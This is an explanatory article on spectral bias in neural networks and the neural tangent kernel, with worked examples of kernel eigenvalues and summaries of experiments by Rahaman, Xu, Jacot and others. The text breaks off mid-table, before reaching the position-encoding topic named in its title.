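# The neural tangent kernel and spectral bias: why networks learn high frequencies slowly, and what this means for position encodings in transformers

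## Frequency, kernels and the order in which networks learn

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. Two groups described it independently in the summer of 2018. In the same year, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which has since become the main theoretical account of the effect for very wide networks. Engineers later used the idea to interpret and modify position encodings in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Position encodings mark where each token is in a text.

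### Functions as sums of waves

The function f(x) = sin x + sin 8x, for x between 0 and 2π, has components at frequencies 1 and 8, each with amplitude 1. The first term completes one cycle over that range and the second completes eight. Between x = π/16 and x = 3π/16, sin x rises from about 0.20 to 0.56, while sin 8x falls from 1 to −1.

Fourier analysis reverses this construction, recovering the amplitudes from the values of f. The amplitude of sin kx is the integral of f(x) sin kx over the range, divided by π. For this f, the result is 1 at k = 1 and k = 8 and zero at every other whole number, because the product of two sine waves with different whole-number frequencies integrates to zero over the full range. Cosines work the same way. Nearly any function met in practice is a sum of such waves, though one with jumps or sharp corners needs many high-frequency waves. The discrete Fourier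 transform is the version of this calculation for evenly spaced samples.

"Frequency" here means how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, not how often an example occurs in the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this the response frequency to distinguish it from the image frequency, which is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel values. The response frequency of a digit classifier concerns how its output changes as those values change, so it can be low even when the images have sharp edges.

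### Residuals, kernels and eigenvalues

Each training input x_i has a target y_i. The residual is the target minus the prediction, r_i = y_i − f(x_i), and the squared-error loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply.

A model with one parameter, f(x) = θx, shows how gradient descent works. If the targets are 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and θ starts at 0, the residuals are 2 and 4. Each step changes θ by the step size η times the sum of each residual times its input. That sum is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, so with η = 0.1, θ moves to 1 and the residuals fall to 1 and 2. The next step moves θ to 1.5 and halves the residuals again.

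Both examples act on the same parameter, so the residual at one input also changes the prediction at the other. An example at x' with residual r' adds ηx'r' to θ, which adds η·x·x'·r' to the prediction at x. The factor x·x' is a simple kernel, a function k(x, x') that gives how strongly a training example at x' affects the prediction at x. A more typical kernel decreases as the inputs get farther apart. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2) equals 1 when the inputs are the same, about 0.6 when they are one unit apart and about 0.1 at two units.

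Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), with one kernel centred on each training input x_i. Finding the weights a_i requires the Gram matrix K, which contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs. For training inputs at 0 and 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a Gram matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Fitting the targets (1, 1) takes weights of 0.625 each, while fitting (1, −1) takes weights of 2.5 and −2.5. The second pair is four times as large because the two kernels overlap and, when their weights have opposite signs, partly cancel.

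The factor of four is the ratio of K's two eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying K by (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4), so the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4.

One can also reach the kernel fit gradually, with each residual changing every prediction in proportion to the kernel. Each step replaces the vector of residuals r by r − ηKr. The part of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, independently of the rest. Suppose η = 0.5 and the residuals are (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). After one step the residuals are (1, −0.6). The second prediction was already right, but the first example's residual has moved it off target. After five steps the residuals are about (0.33, −0.33), so the shared part of the error has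 almost vanished and the difference between neighbours remains.

With a third input at 2, the rows of the Gram matrix become (1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 1). Its three eigenvectors already look like waves:

| Pattern at inputs 0, 1, 2 | Sign changes | Eigenvalue | Share of the error left after five steps, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 3) | 0 | 1.9 | under 0.001% |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.9 | 5% |
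| (2, −3, 2) | 2 | 0.2 | 59% |

The more often a pattern changes sign, the smaller its eigenvalue and the longer its error lasts. This order depends on the kernel's values. If the two-point matrix had −0.6 in place of 0.6, the alternating pattern (1, −1) would have the eigenvalue 1.6, and the network would learn it first.

### The first experiments

The name "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues posted in June 2018 and presented at ICML in 2019. In their main experiment, they trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with random phases and frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. They sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points, or four per cycle of the fastest wave. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Every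 100 training steps, they took the discrete Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its magnitude at each target frequency by the amplitude in the target. A value near 1 meant the network had reproduced that wave's amplitude.

The network learned the low frequencies first. To check whether it was simply fitting the largest waves first, Rahaman and colleagues ran a second version in which the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The order stayed the same. Each of the 80,000 training steps used the whole dataset, but the optimizer was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter separately. This matters for the theory because it means the experiment does not test plain gradient descent.

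Rahaman and colleagues also tested how a trained network responds to changes in its weights. They trained on frequencies 10 to 50 with equal amplitudes, then moved all the parameters a set distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave survived, averaging over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves faded under much smaller disturbances than the low-frequency ones. They take this to mean that high-frequency output depends on many parameters being finely tuned to one another, and that the settings that produce it fill only a small volume of parameter space. The measurement is more persuasive than their proof of the volume claim. The proof shows that with capped weights, no setting produces more than a given small amplitude beyond some cutoff frequency, but it leaves open what happens at the moderate frequencies in the experiment. Robustness after training also doesn't establish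 how quickly the network learned each frequency, although both the fragility of high frequencies and their slow learning are consistent with fast oscillations being hard to construct.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, posted the following month, found the same order and named it the F-Principle. Their target was sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 to make a staircase and sampled at 600 points between −10 and 10. As before, the higher-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. The network had four hidden layers and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. At each peak in the target's Fourier transform, they tracked the relative error, which is the size of the difference between the network's Fourier coefficient and the target's, divided by the size of the target's. The peaks converged one after another,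 from low frequency to high. The paper reports the same behaviour in networks with one to tens of hidden layers, and with both tanh and ReLU. It also reports the behaviour with both plain gradient descent and Adam, which addresses a question left open by Rahaman and colleagues' choice of optimiser.

In their experiments, however, the order was hard to make out when the initial weights were large, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, and the network's output fluctuated strongly before training. Such a network still fitted its training data, but it did badly on the points in between, where the initial fluctuations remained.

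### From sine waves to images

Images are harder to analyze because a full Fourier transform over 784 input dimensions is infeasible, since even two values per dimension would mean 2^784 frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues instead added noise of a known frequency to MNIST labels and validated the network against the clean labels. Low-frequency noise caused a lasting increase in validation error. With high-frequency noise, the error dipped early in training, then rose as the network fit the noise. In a follow-up, they replaced the sine waves with the eigenvectors of a Gaussian kernel's Gram matrix. They had checked on 50 evenly spaced points that these eigenvectors resemble sine waves of increasing frequency. Measured this way, the network had matched the clean target by around the 200th iteration, when the validation error was lowest.

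Xu and colleagues objected that added noise contaminates the labels, and looked for tests that leave the data unchanged. In 2018 they projected every image onto the single direction in which the images vary most, which makes the problem one-dimensional. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the selected low frequencies converged first. But one direction out of hundreds or thousands is weak evidence, and in 2019 they added a coarser test that covers all directions at once. They replaced each label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, and called this the low-frequency part and the remainder the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the two relative errors during training. The low-frequency error fell faster in every case they tried, including VGG16, a large image classifier of the time. It did so with cross-entropy,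 the usual loss for classification, as well as with squared error. However, this method can only compare two broad frequency bands.

Spectral bias attracted interest partly because it might help explain the old puzzle of why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. If the data are mostly low-frequency, a network that learns low frequencies first will tend to fill the gaps between examples correctly. Xu and colleagues found that low frequencies dominate the MNIST and CIFAR10 labels along the directions they examined. They contrasted this with the parity function, whose output flips whenever any one of its inputs flips. This function is almost entirely high-frequency, and their network fitted the training examples but failed on the rest.

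### How general the effect is

Later work has found the same order well beyond these first settings. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025), a review of methods for solving differential equations, describes it as widely observed across network structures, loss functions and optimisers, including quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to choose each step. Xu helped to discover the effect and so is not neutral, but other groups have found it too. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured it in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Changes that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones only near actual examples, which complicates the idea that smoother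 functions are always better. For time-series forecasting, *FreIE* (2025) documents the bias in linear as well as nonlinear models, so the shape of the activation function cannot be the whole cause.

The finding that networks learn low frequencies before high ones is better established than the claim that this order is the core principle behind deep learning's success. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026), a review written for quantum computing researchers, treats the order as an empirical finding and the claim as a hypothesis.

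### What sets the speed?

Improving an answer step by step does not by itself favour low frequencies. Xu and colleagues made this point in 2019 by applying a neural network and the Jacobi method, a classical way of solving equations by repeated correction, to Poisson's equation in one dimension. They tracked three peaks in the solution's Fourier transform. The network got the low-frequency components right first, whereas the Jacobi method began with the high-frequency ones. The Jacobi method is slow to correct low frequencies because, on a grid of n intervals, each step multiplies the error at frequency k by cos(kπ/n), which is very close to 1 when k is small.

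The early papers on networks had no such formula. Rahaman and colleagues derived an upper bound for ReLU networks. The residual at frequency k can change no faster than a constant times k^(−Δ), where Δ lies between 1 and the number of input dimensions. With a single input, doubling the frequency halves the bound. However, the bound cannot predict how many steps a network will take to learn a given wave. The three-point example and the Jacobi method each have a matrix that sets the rate for every pattern. What plays that role in a neural network, and what rate does it set for each frequency?

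## How the neural tangent kernel describes training

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives the matrix that determines how fast training reduces a neural network's errors. The kernel follows from the chain rule and exists for any network whose output is differentiable with respect to its parameters.

### From a gradient step to a kernel

Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to the parameters. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the change in the output at x per unit change in that parameter. When the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters by

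Δθ = η Σ r_i ∇f(x_i).

Because all the examples share these parameters, the step changes the output at other inputs too. For a small step, the change at x is the inner product of ∇f(x) and Δθ, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries:

Δf(x) ≈ η Σ r_i ∇f(x)·∇f(x_i).

The inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x') is the NTK, written Θ(x, x'). It is large when the outputs at x and x' depend on the same parameters in the same way. In the one-parameter model f(x) = θx, the gradient at x is x, so the NTK is x·x', the kernel that came up earlier.

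The derivation so far holds for networks of any width. The approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink. In this limit, called gradient flow, training runs continuously in a time t equal to the number of steps times η. The eigenvalue calculation for the three-point example also relied on a matrix that stayed the same from step to step. But the gradients usually depend on the current parameters, with the model θx being an exception. In a network with a hidden layer, this dependence makes the kernel change during training.

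### Why width keeps the kernel still

A very small network shows both the problem and how width removes it. It has one input, n hidden neurons that pass their input on unchanged, and one output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_j w_j x.

Neuron j has an incoming weight w_j and an outgoing weight a_j. The derivative of the output is w_j x/√n with respect to a_j, and a_j x/√n with respect to w_j. The NTK is therefore K·x·x', where K is the average of a_j² + w_j² over the neurons. If all the weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, K varies a lot from one narrow network to the next but is almost always close to 2 in a wide network.

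Suppose the network trains on a single example, x = 1 with target 1, starting from an output of 0 and K = 2. Gradient flow keeps K² − 4f(1)²/n at its starting value of 4, so K has risen to √(4 + 4/n) when the output reaches the target. This is an increase of 41% with one neuron, 0.5% with 100 neurons, and 0.005% with 10,000.

The individual weights hardly move either. In the network with 10,000 neurons, each weight changes by about 0.005 times the weight it is paired with. This changes each neuron's contribution to the output by about 0.0001, and because all 10,000 changes are in the same direction, they add up to 1. The same weight changes raise a_j² + w_j² for some neurons and lower it for others, so their effects on K mostly cancel.

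This behaviour depends on the factor 1/√n in front of the sum as well as on width. If the factor were 1/n, each weight would have to change by about half the value of its partner, however many neurons there were.

### The theorems

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved the corresponding results for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with nonlinear activations. All weights and biases start as independent standard normal draws. Each neuron divides a weighted sum of the n outputs of the layer below by √n, then adds its bias times a constant β. Dividing by √n shrinks the gradients of the weights but not those of the biases, so β scales the bias gradients to restore the balance. The paper's experiments used β = 0.1.

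Practitioners usually leave out the division and start with smaller weights instead. Both versions can represent the same functions, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that they also train identically once the learning rates are rescaled for the width.

Jacot and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, before training, the NTK converges to a deterministic kernel as the hidden layers widen. This limit is the same for every random draw of the parameters and depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. The theorem holds for any activation with a bounded slope, such as ReLU.

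A recursion gives the limiting kernel one layer at a time:

Θ^(L+1)(x, x') = Θ^(L)(x, x') · Σ̇^(L+1)(x, x') + Σ^(L+1)(x, x').

Here L is the number of weight layers. A network with L = 1 has no hidden layer, and its kernel Θ^(1) is x·x'/n_0 + β², where n_0 is the number of input coordinates.

The term Σ^(L+1) comes from training the last layer. The output's gradient with respect to one of this layer's weights is the activation of the neuron below, divided by √n. Multiplying the gradients at x and x' and summing over the weights gives the average product of the neurons' activations at x and x'. As the layer gets wider, this average converges to its expected value, and the bias adds β². The result is also the covariance between the untrained network's outputs at x and x', over random draws of the parameters.

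The product Θ^(L)·Σ̇^(L+1) comes from training all the earlier layers. A change in an early weight affects the output only through the last hidden layer, where each neuron scales it by the slope of its activation function. Σ̇^(L+1) is the expected product of those slopes at x and x', and it multiplies Θ^(L), the kernel of the shallower network. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so for ReLU Σ̇^(L+1) is the fraction of neurons active for both inputs.

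The recursion is easy to evaluate for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, with inputs on the unit circle an angle φ apart. The values below are rounded:

| Angle φ between inputs | Neurons active for both | From the earlier layer | From the last layer | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 60° | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.152 | 0.236 |
| 120° | 1/6 | −0.042 | 0.027 | −0.014 |
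| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A training example most affects the prediction at its own input. It has no effect at the point directly opposite on the circle, because no neuron is active at both points.

The NTK also stays at this limit during training, under stronger conditions (Theorem 2). The activation function must be twice differentiable, with a bounded second derivative. The theorem covers a fixed period of training, and the residuals added up over that period must stay bounded. This always holds for squared error, because the residuals only shrink. The widths also go to infinity one layer at a time, so the first hidden layer becomes infinitely wide before the second begins to grow. Jacot and colleagues chose this order because it makes the proofs much simpler, and they expected the result to hold if all the layers grew together.

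The proof shows that the weights and activations change at a rate at most proportional to 1/√n, so each neuron's total movement over a fixed period is at most of order 1/√n. If the activation function has a bounded second derivative, the same limit applies to changes in its slopes. The kernel is built from weights, activations and slopes, so it also changes by at most this order. The argument about slopes fails for ReLU, because a tiny change in a neuron's input can make the slope jump from 0 to 1. Jacot and colleagues still used ReLU in all their experiments, and remarked that the smoothness conditions did not seem strictly necessary.

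They also called it somewhat counterintuitive that hidden activations barely change, since hidden layers are supposed to learn good representations of the data. They explained it the same way as the small example above does, by noting that each neuron's change shrinks but the number of neurons grows.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this in two-layer ReLU networks trained on text. The last hidden layer moved a distance of 4.9 from its initial activations at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while no single neuron moved by more than about 0.1 on average, so small changes do add up. However, the largest single change rose from 0.096 to 0.138 between the two widths, although it should shrink according to the limiting theory. The kernel can also stay fixed while the whole layer moves a sizeable distance, because the length of a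 vector of n activations grows like √n, and a movement of constant length becomes a smaller fraction of it as n grows.

### Exponential decay of the error

Once the kernel is fixed, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, as in kernel regression. After a time t there have been t/η steps, and as the steps shrink, (1 − ηλ)^(t/η) tends to e^(−λt). For squared error, then, each component of the error follows

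error_i(t) = e^(−λ_i t) · error_i(0).

A component with eigenvalue λ_i falls to 37% of its initial size in time 1/λ_i, independently of the others. Halving the eigenvalue doubles the time needed to reach any given accuracy.

For example, the table above contains every entry of the Gram matrix for six training inputs spaced 60° apart on the unit circle. Its eigenvectors are waves around the circle. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 0.94, waves with one cycle have 0.75, and waves with two cycles have 0.28.

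Suppose the targets are cos φ + cos 2φ, where φ is now each input's position on the circle, and the network starts with an output of zero everywhere. The error then has two components, one for each eigenvalue:

| Time t | One-cycle error left (λ = 0.75) | Two-cycle error left (λ = 0.28) | Prediction at 180° (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 57% | −0.35 |
| 4 | 5% | 33% | −0.28 |
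| 16 | under 0.001% | 1% | −0.01 |

At 180° the two waves in the target cancel, so the initial prediction of zero is already correct. Training makes it worse at first, because the network learns the one-cycle wave before the two-cycle wave that cancels it.

The sixth eigenvector alternates between 1 and −1 around the circle. Its eigenvalue is 0.5 − 2(0.236) + 2(−0.014) − 0, which is zero. An infinitely wide network of this kind would make no progress on alternating targets, however long it trained. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) contains a general proof of this kind of failure, using points in opposite pairs.

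Proposition 2 of Jacot and colleagues gives conditions under which every component of the training error eventually vanishes. If the activation function is not a polynomial, its slope is bounded and the network has at least one hidden layer, the limiting kernel is positive-definite on the unit sphere, meaning that every eigenvalue is above zero for any finite set of distinct inputs on the sphere. The proof relies on β, which scales the biases, being positive, and the six-point network fails because it has no biases. Even when the proposition applies, it gives no positive lower bound on the eigenvalues. A component with an eigenvalue of one millionth will vanish in theory but may hardly change in any practical amount of training.

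The fixed kernel also determines what the network predicts between the training points. At the end of training, the network equals its initial random function plus a kernel regression fit to the initial residuals. This is the same as a kernel regression fit to the targets plus a remnant of the initial function, which is zero at every training point but generally not in between. This is consistent with Xu, Zhang and Xiao's observation that fluctuations persist in networks with large initial weights.

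### The first experiments on the kernel

Jacot and colleagues checked how closely finite networks match these limits. To test the kernel, they used networks with three hidden layers, each 500 or 10,000 neurons wide, with ten random initialisations at each width. They fixed one input on the unit circle and plotted the NTK between it and the other points on the circle. The average kernel was very similar at both widths, but it varied less between initialisations in the wider networks.

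They then trained the networks for 200 steps to reproduce the product of the two input coordinates. At width 500, the kernel grew noticeably during training, an effect they called inflation, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. In the small network whose neurons pass their input on unchanged, K also rises as the output moves away from zero, and it rises more when there are fewer neurons.

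A second experiment tested the predictions between training points. It trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of the circle for 1,000 steps, again from ten initialisations each, and compared the spread of the resulting functions with the predicted spread. The two were close, even at width 50. But four points are an easy test, so the agreement may not hold for larger datasets.

In the most direct test of the decay law, Jacot and colleagues used 512 MNIST digits. They average over the examples instead of summing, which divides each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix by 512. The three largest eigenvalues were then 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. With their learning rate of 1, the corresponding errors should take about 22, 930 and 1,280 steps to fall to 37% of their initial values. The first eigenfunction was almost constant across the digits, so the network should learn the average output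 about 40 times faster than anything else.

To isolate one component, they set the target to the network's initial function plus 0.5 times the second eigenfunction. In the infinite-width limit, the error should then shrink as 0.5e^(−0.00108t), with no component in any other direction. They trained two networks at each of the widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Wider networks deviated less from the predicted straight line, and their error was closer to the predicted curve.

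Surprisingly, the narrower networks converged faster. Jacot and colleagues suggest that kernel inflation may be the reason, since multiplying the kernel by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor. They add that the number of steps alone is not a fair measure of speed, because wide networks have more stable kernels and so should be able to use larger learning rates.

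These results are good evidence that the kernel changes less in wider networks. They are weaker evidence for the recursion, because the theoretical predictions used a kernel taken from a network of width 10,000 rather than one computed from the formula. They also don't test the order in which a network learns components, because the MNIST target contained only one eigenfunction.

### Weaker conditions

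Other researchers soon removed the most artificial conditions. Lee and colleagues let all the hidden layers grow together and proved that, below a critical learning rate, the network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearisation, the model obtained by holding the parameter gradients at their initial values. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) called the original proof "slightly heuristic" and showed that a ReLU network of sufficient finite width, trained to convergence, predicts almost the same value at a test point as kernel regression with the NTK.

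*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports a later theorem that covers all training times and all inputs at once for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of exponential decay for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh.

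Cross-entropy is harder to analyse than squared error. If each label assigns probability 1 to one class, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so they increase without limit and the parameters eventually leave the region where the kernel is constant. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found that the kernel stays nearly constant in wide networks if either the parameters are penalised for moving away from their initial values or the labels give every class a positive probability. The simple exponential law still doesn't apply, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is not proportional to the difference between target and output.

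The theory is also limited for deep networks, because its theorems fix the number of layers and then let the width grow. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved that as layers are added, the infinite-width kernel loses almost all information about how the inputs differ. In their tests on MNIST with 300 layers, training with the fixed kernel did no better than guessing, while ordinary training of the network still worked if the initial weights had a suitable variance.

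### Early stopping and frequency

Jacot and colleagues used the decay law to argue for early stopping, which means ending training before the network fully fits its training data. The network fits components with large eigenvalues faster than those with small ones. If the components with small eigenvalues are mostly noise, stopping early keeps most of the signal and leaves out much of the noise.

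In the six-point example, a network that stops training at t = 4 has learned 95% of the one-cycle wave and 67% of the two-cycle wave. Stopping then helps if the two-cycle wave is an accident of the sample, but if it is part of the true function, the network is missing a third of it. The decay law gives the order in which a network fits the components, but we need the data to determine which of them are noise.

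Jacot and colleagues mention frequency only in passing, as part of this argument. To illustrate why directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, they note that for the RBF (Gaussian) kernel, lower eigenvalues correspond to high-frequency functions. They do not show that the same holds for the NTK.

The link to spectral bias came from later work, as Belis and colleagues note in their review. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proved that, with enough width and data, the eigenvalues of the NTK control how fast the training error falls along each eigenfunction. It also showed that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reported that NTK eigenvalues decrease steadily as frequency rises.

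*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) attributes the slow learning of high frequencies directly to the NTK, under which each component takes about 1/λ_k steps to learn. A full explanation of spectral bias must also show why the NTK's eigenvalues fall with frequency, because the decay law holds for any fixed kernel, including one whose largest eigenvalues belong to high frequencies.

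## Why the kernel's eigenvalues fall as frequency rises

The eigenfunctions of the NTK and the order of their eigenvalues depend on the shape of the kernel and where the inputs lie. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, we can find every eigenvalue of a simple ReLU network's NTK with a little calculus.

### Why waves are eigenfunctions on a circle

Suppose the training inputs lie evenly around the unit circle, and there are so many that we can replace averages over them with integrals. The initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating two inputs together leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. The kernel therefore depends only on the angle φ between the inputs, and we can write it as κ(φ), with κ(−φ) = κ(φ).

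Now let the residual be a cosine wave of frequency k. An input at position a receives a push from the training input at a + φ, for every φ, and the total is the average of κ(φ) cos k(a + φ). The cosine splits into cos ka cos kφ − sin ka sin kφ. The sine part averages to zero, because sin kφ changes sign between φ and −φ and κ doesn't. This leaves λ_k cos ka, where

λ_k = (1/π) ∫ κ(φ) cos kφ dφ, with φ running from 0 to π.

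So the kernel multiplies the wave by λ_k. A sine wave of frequency k has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are therefore the kernel's Fourier coefficients. As Belis and colleagues note, this requires evenly spread data and a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs.

The formula also suggests why low frequencies tend to have large eigenvalues. The kernel is largest when the inputs are close together, and a slow wave hardly changes over such short distances, so the contributions to the integral add up. A fast wave changes sign many times, so most of the contributions cancel. How completely they cancel depends on how smooth κ is.

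### A ReLU network worked in full

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study a two-layer ReLU network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, without biases. They scale it so that κ(0) = 2. On the circle, its kernel is

κ(φ) = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ]/π for φ from 0 to π.

This is four times the ReLU kernel tabulated in the previous section, so only the time scale differs.

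To find λ_k, replace 2 cos φ cos kφ with cos (k + 1)φ + cos (k − 1)φ. The integral of (π − φ) cos mφ from 0 to π is 2/m² when m is odd, zero when m is even and not zero, and π²/2 when m = 0. For even k, both k + 1 and k − 1 are odd, so these terms give 2/(k + 1)² + 2/(k − 1)². The sin φ term adds −2/(k² − 1). Dividing the total by π² gives

λ_k = (2/π²)(k² + 3)/(k² − 1)² for even k.

For k = 1, only the m = 0 term is nonzero, and λ_1 = 1/2. For odd k ≥ 3, every term is zero.

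The time needed to cut a component's error to 1% is ln 100 divided by its eigenvalue, or about 4.6/λ_k:

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue λ_k | Time to 1% error | Share of λ_k from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.158 | 29 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.017 | 270 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 1,350 | 3% |
| 16 | 0.0008 | 5,700 | 0.8% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 23,000 | 0.2% |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 0 | never | – |

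At high frequencies λ_k approaches 2/(π²k²), so a component with twice the frequency takes four times as long to learn. The alternating targets in the previous section's six-point example are cos 3φ sampled every 60°, which is why their eigenvalue was zero.

### Why a kink gives a power law

Integrating the formula for λ_k by parts twice shows how smoothness enters:

λ_k = [κ′(π) cos kπ − κ′(0)]/(πk²) − (1/(πk²)) ∫ κ″(φ) cos kφ dφ.

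Here κ′(0) is the slope just to the right of zero, and κ′(π) is the slope just to the left of π. If κ is smooth all the way around the circle, both slopes are zero by symmetry. Only the last term then remains, and we can keep integrating it by parts, gaining a factor of 1/k each time, until we reach a derivative of κ that jumps. A smoother kernel allows more of these steps, so its eigenvalues fall faster.

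For the ReLU kernel the process stops immediately, because κ′(0) = −1/π and κ′(π) = 1/π. The kernel has sharp peaks where the inputs coincide and where they are opposite. Together the peaks contribute (1 + cos kπ)/(π²k²), which is 2/(π²k²) for even k and zero for odd k.

The kink comes from ReLU neurons switching on and off. Each neuron is active on half of the circle, so the fraction active for both of two inputs separated by an angle φ is 1/2 − φ/(2π). This fraction falls linearly even near φ = 0, where a smooth peak would be flat. It enters the kernel through the gradients of the first-layer weights. The last layer's gradients depend on the activations themselves, which have no jumps, and they contribute only 4/(π²(k² − 1)²) to λ_k for even k. If the network trained only its last layer, reaching 1% error at k = 32 would take about 12 million time units instead of 23,000.

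Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, find a similar pattern for general activation functions. They expand both layers' kernels in powers of the inner product between inputs, and show that the first layer's coefficient for the i-th power is i² times the last layer's. Backpropagation differentiates the activation function, and differentiating sin kx multiplies its amplitude by k. They connect this to edge detection in the early layers of image networks, but the connection is loose because edges involve image frequency, while the theorem is about response frequency.

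The same fourth power appears on an interval if the kinks are fixed at evenly spaced points and only the output weights train. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) shows that applying the kernel to a function f gives the solution w of w″″ = f, with certain conditions at the ends. Differentiating sin ωx four times multiplies it by ω⁴, so apart from effects at the ends, the kernel must divide it by ω⁴.

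Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, used a similar model to show that the bias depends on the activation function. With n ReLU neurons, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest. They compared ReLU with a "hat" function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. When the hats are about as narrow as the spacing between neurons, the ratio stays bounded however many neurons there are. Each neuron then affects only its immediate surroundings, so the kernel is a narrow spike, which contains high frequencies almost as strongly as low ones. They also trained all the weights of networks with 8,000 hidden neurons on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the waves from lowest frequency to highest, but the hat network did not.

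### Odd frequencies and biases

The odd frequencies above 1 are missing in the ReLU example because no hidden neuron contains them, and adding neurons together can't create new frequencies. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. Without a bias, the input z to a hidden neuron is a wave with one cycle around the circle, so the first term contains only frequency 1. The second term repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies.

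Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, proved this for spheres of any dimension. They also trained the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden neurons to fit 51 points from cos 3φ, a wave of odd frequency. The network's output passed through every point but swung widely in between, because it was built from even frequencies. This is possible because different waves can coincide at a finite set of points. At 51 evenly spaced points, for example, cos 48φ has the same values as cos 3φ.

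Adding biases restores the missing frequencies, even if the biases start at zero. The gradient with respect to a hidden neuron's bias is constant on the half of the circle where the neuron is active and zero on the other half. This square wave contains only odd frequencies, apart from its average. Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a network that trains only its hidden layer, including the biases. Up to a common factor, they are 1/k² for odd k from 3 upwards and (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² for even k, so the two series soon become almost equal.

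To test the predicted k² law, Basri and colleagues labelled 1,001 points on a circle with a single wave, trained a network until its error fell to 5% of the initial value, and counted the passes through the data. They repeated this for different frequencies and estimated the power of k at which the time grew. They also ran a version on the ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts k³:

| Network | Power of k, circle | Power of k, sphere |
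|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 3 |
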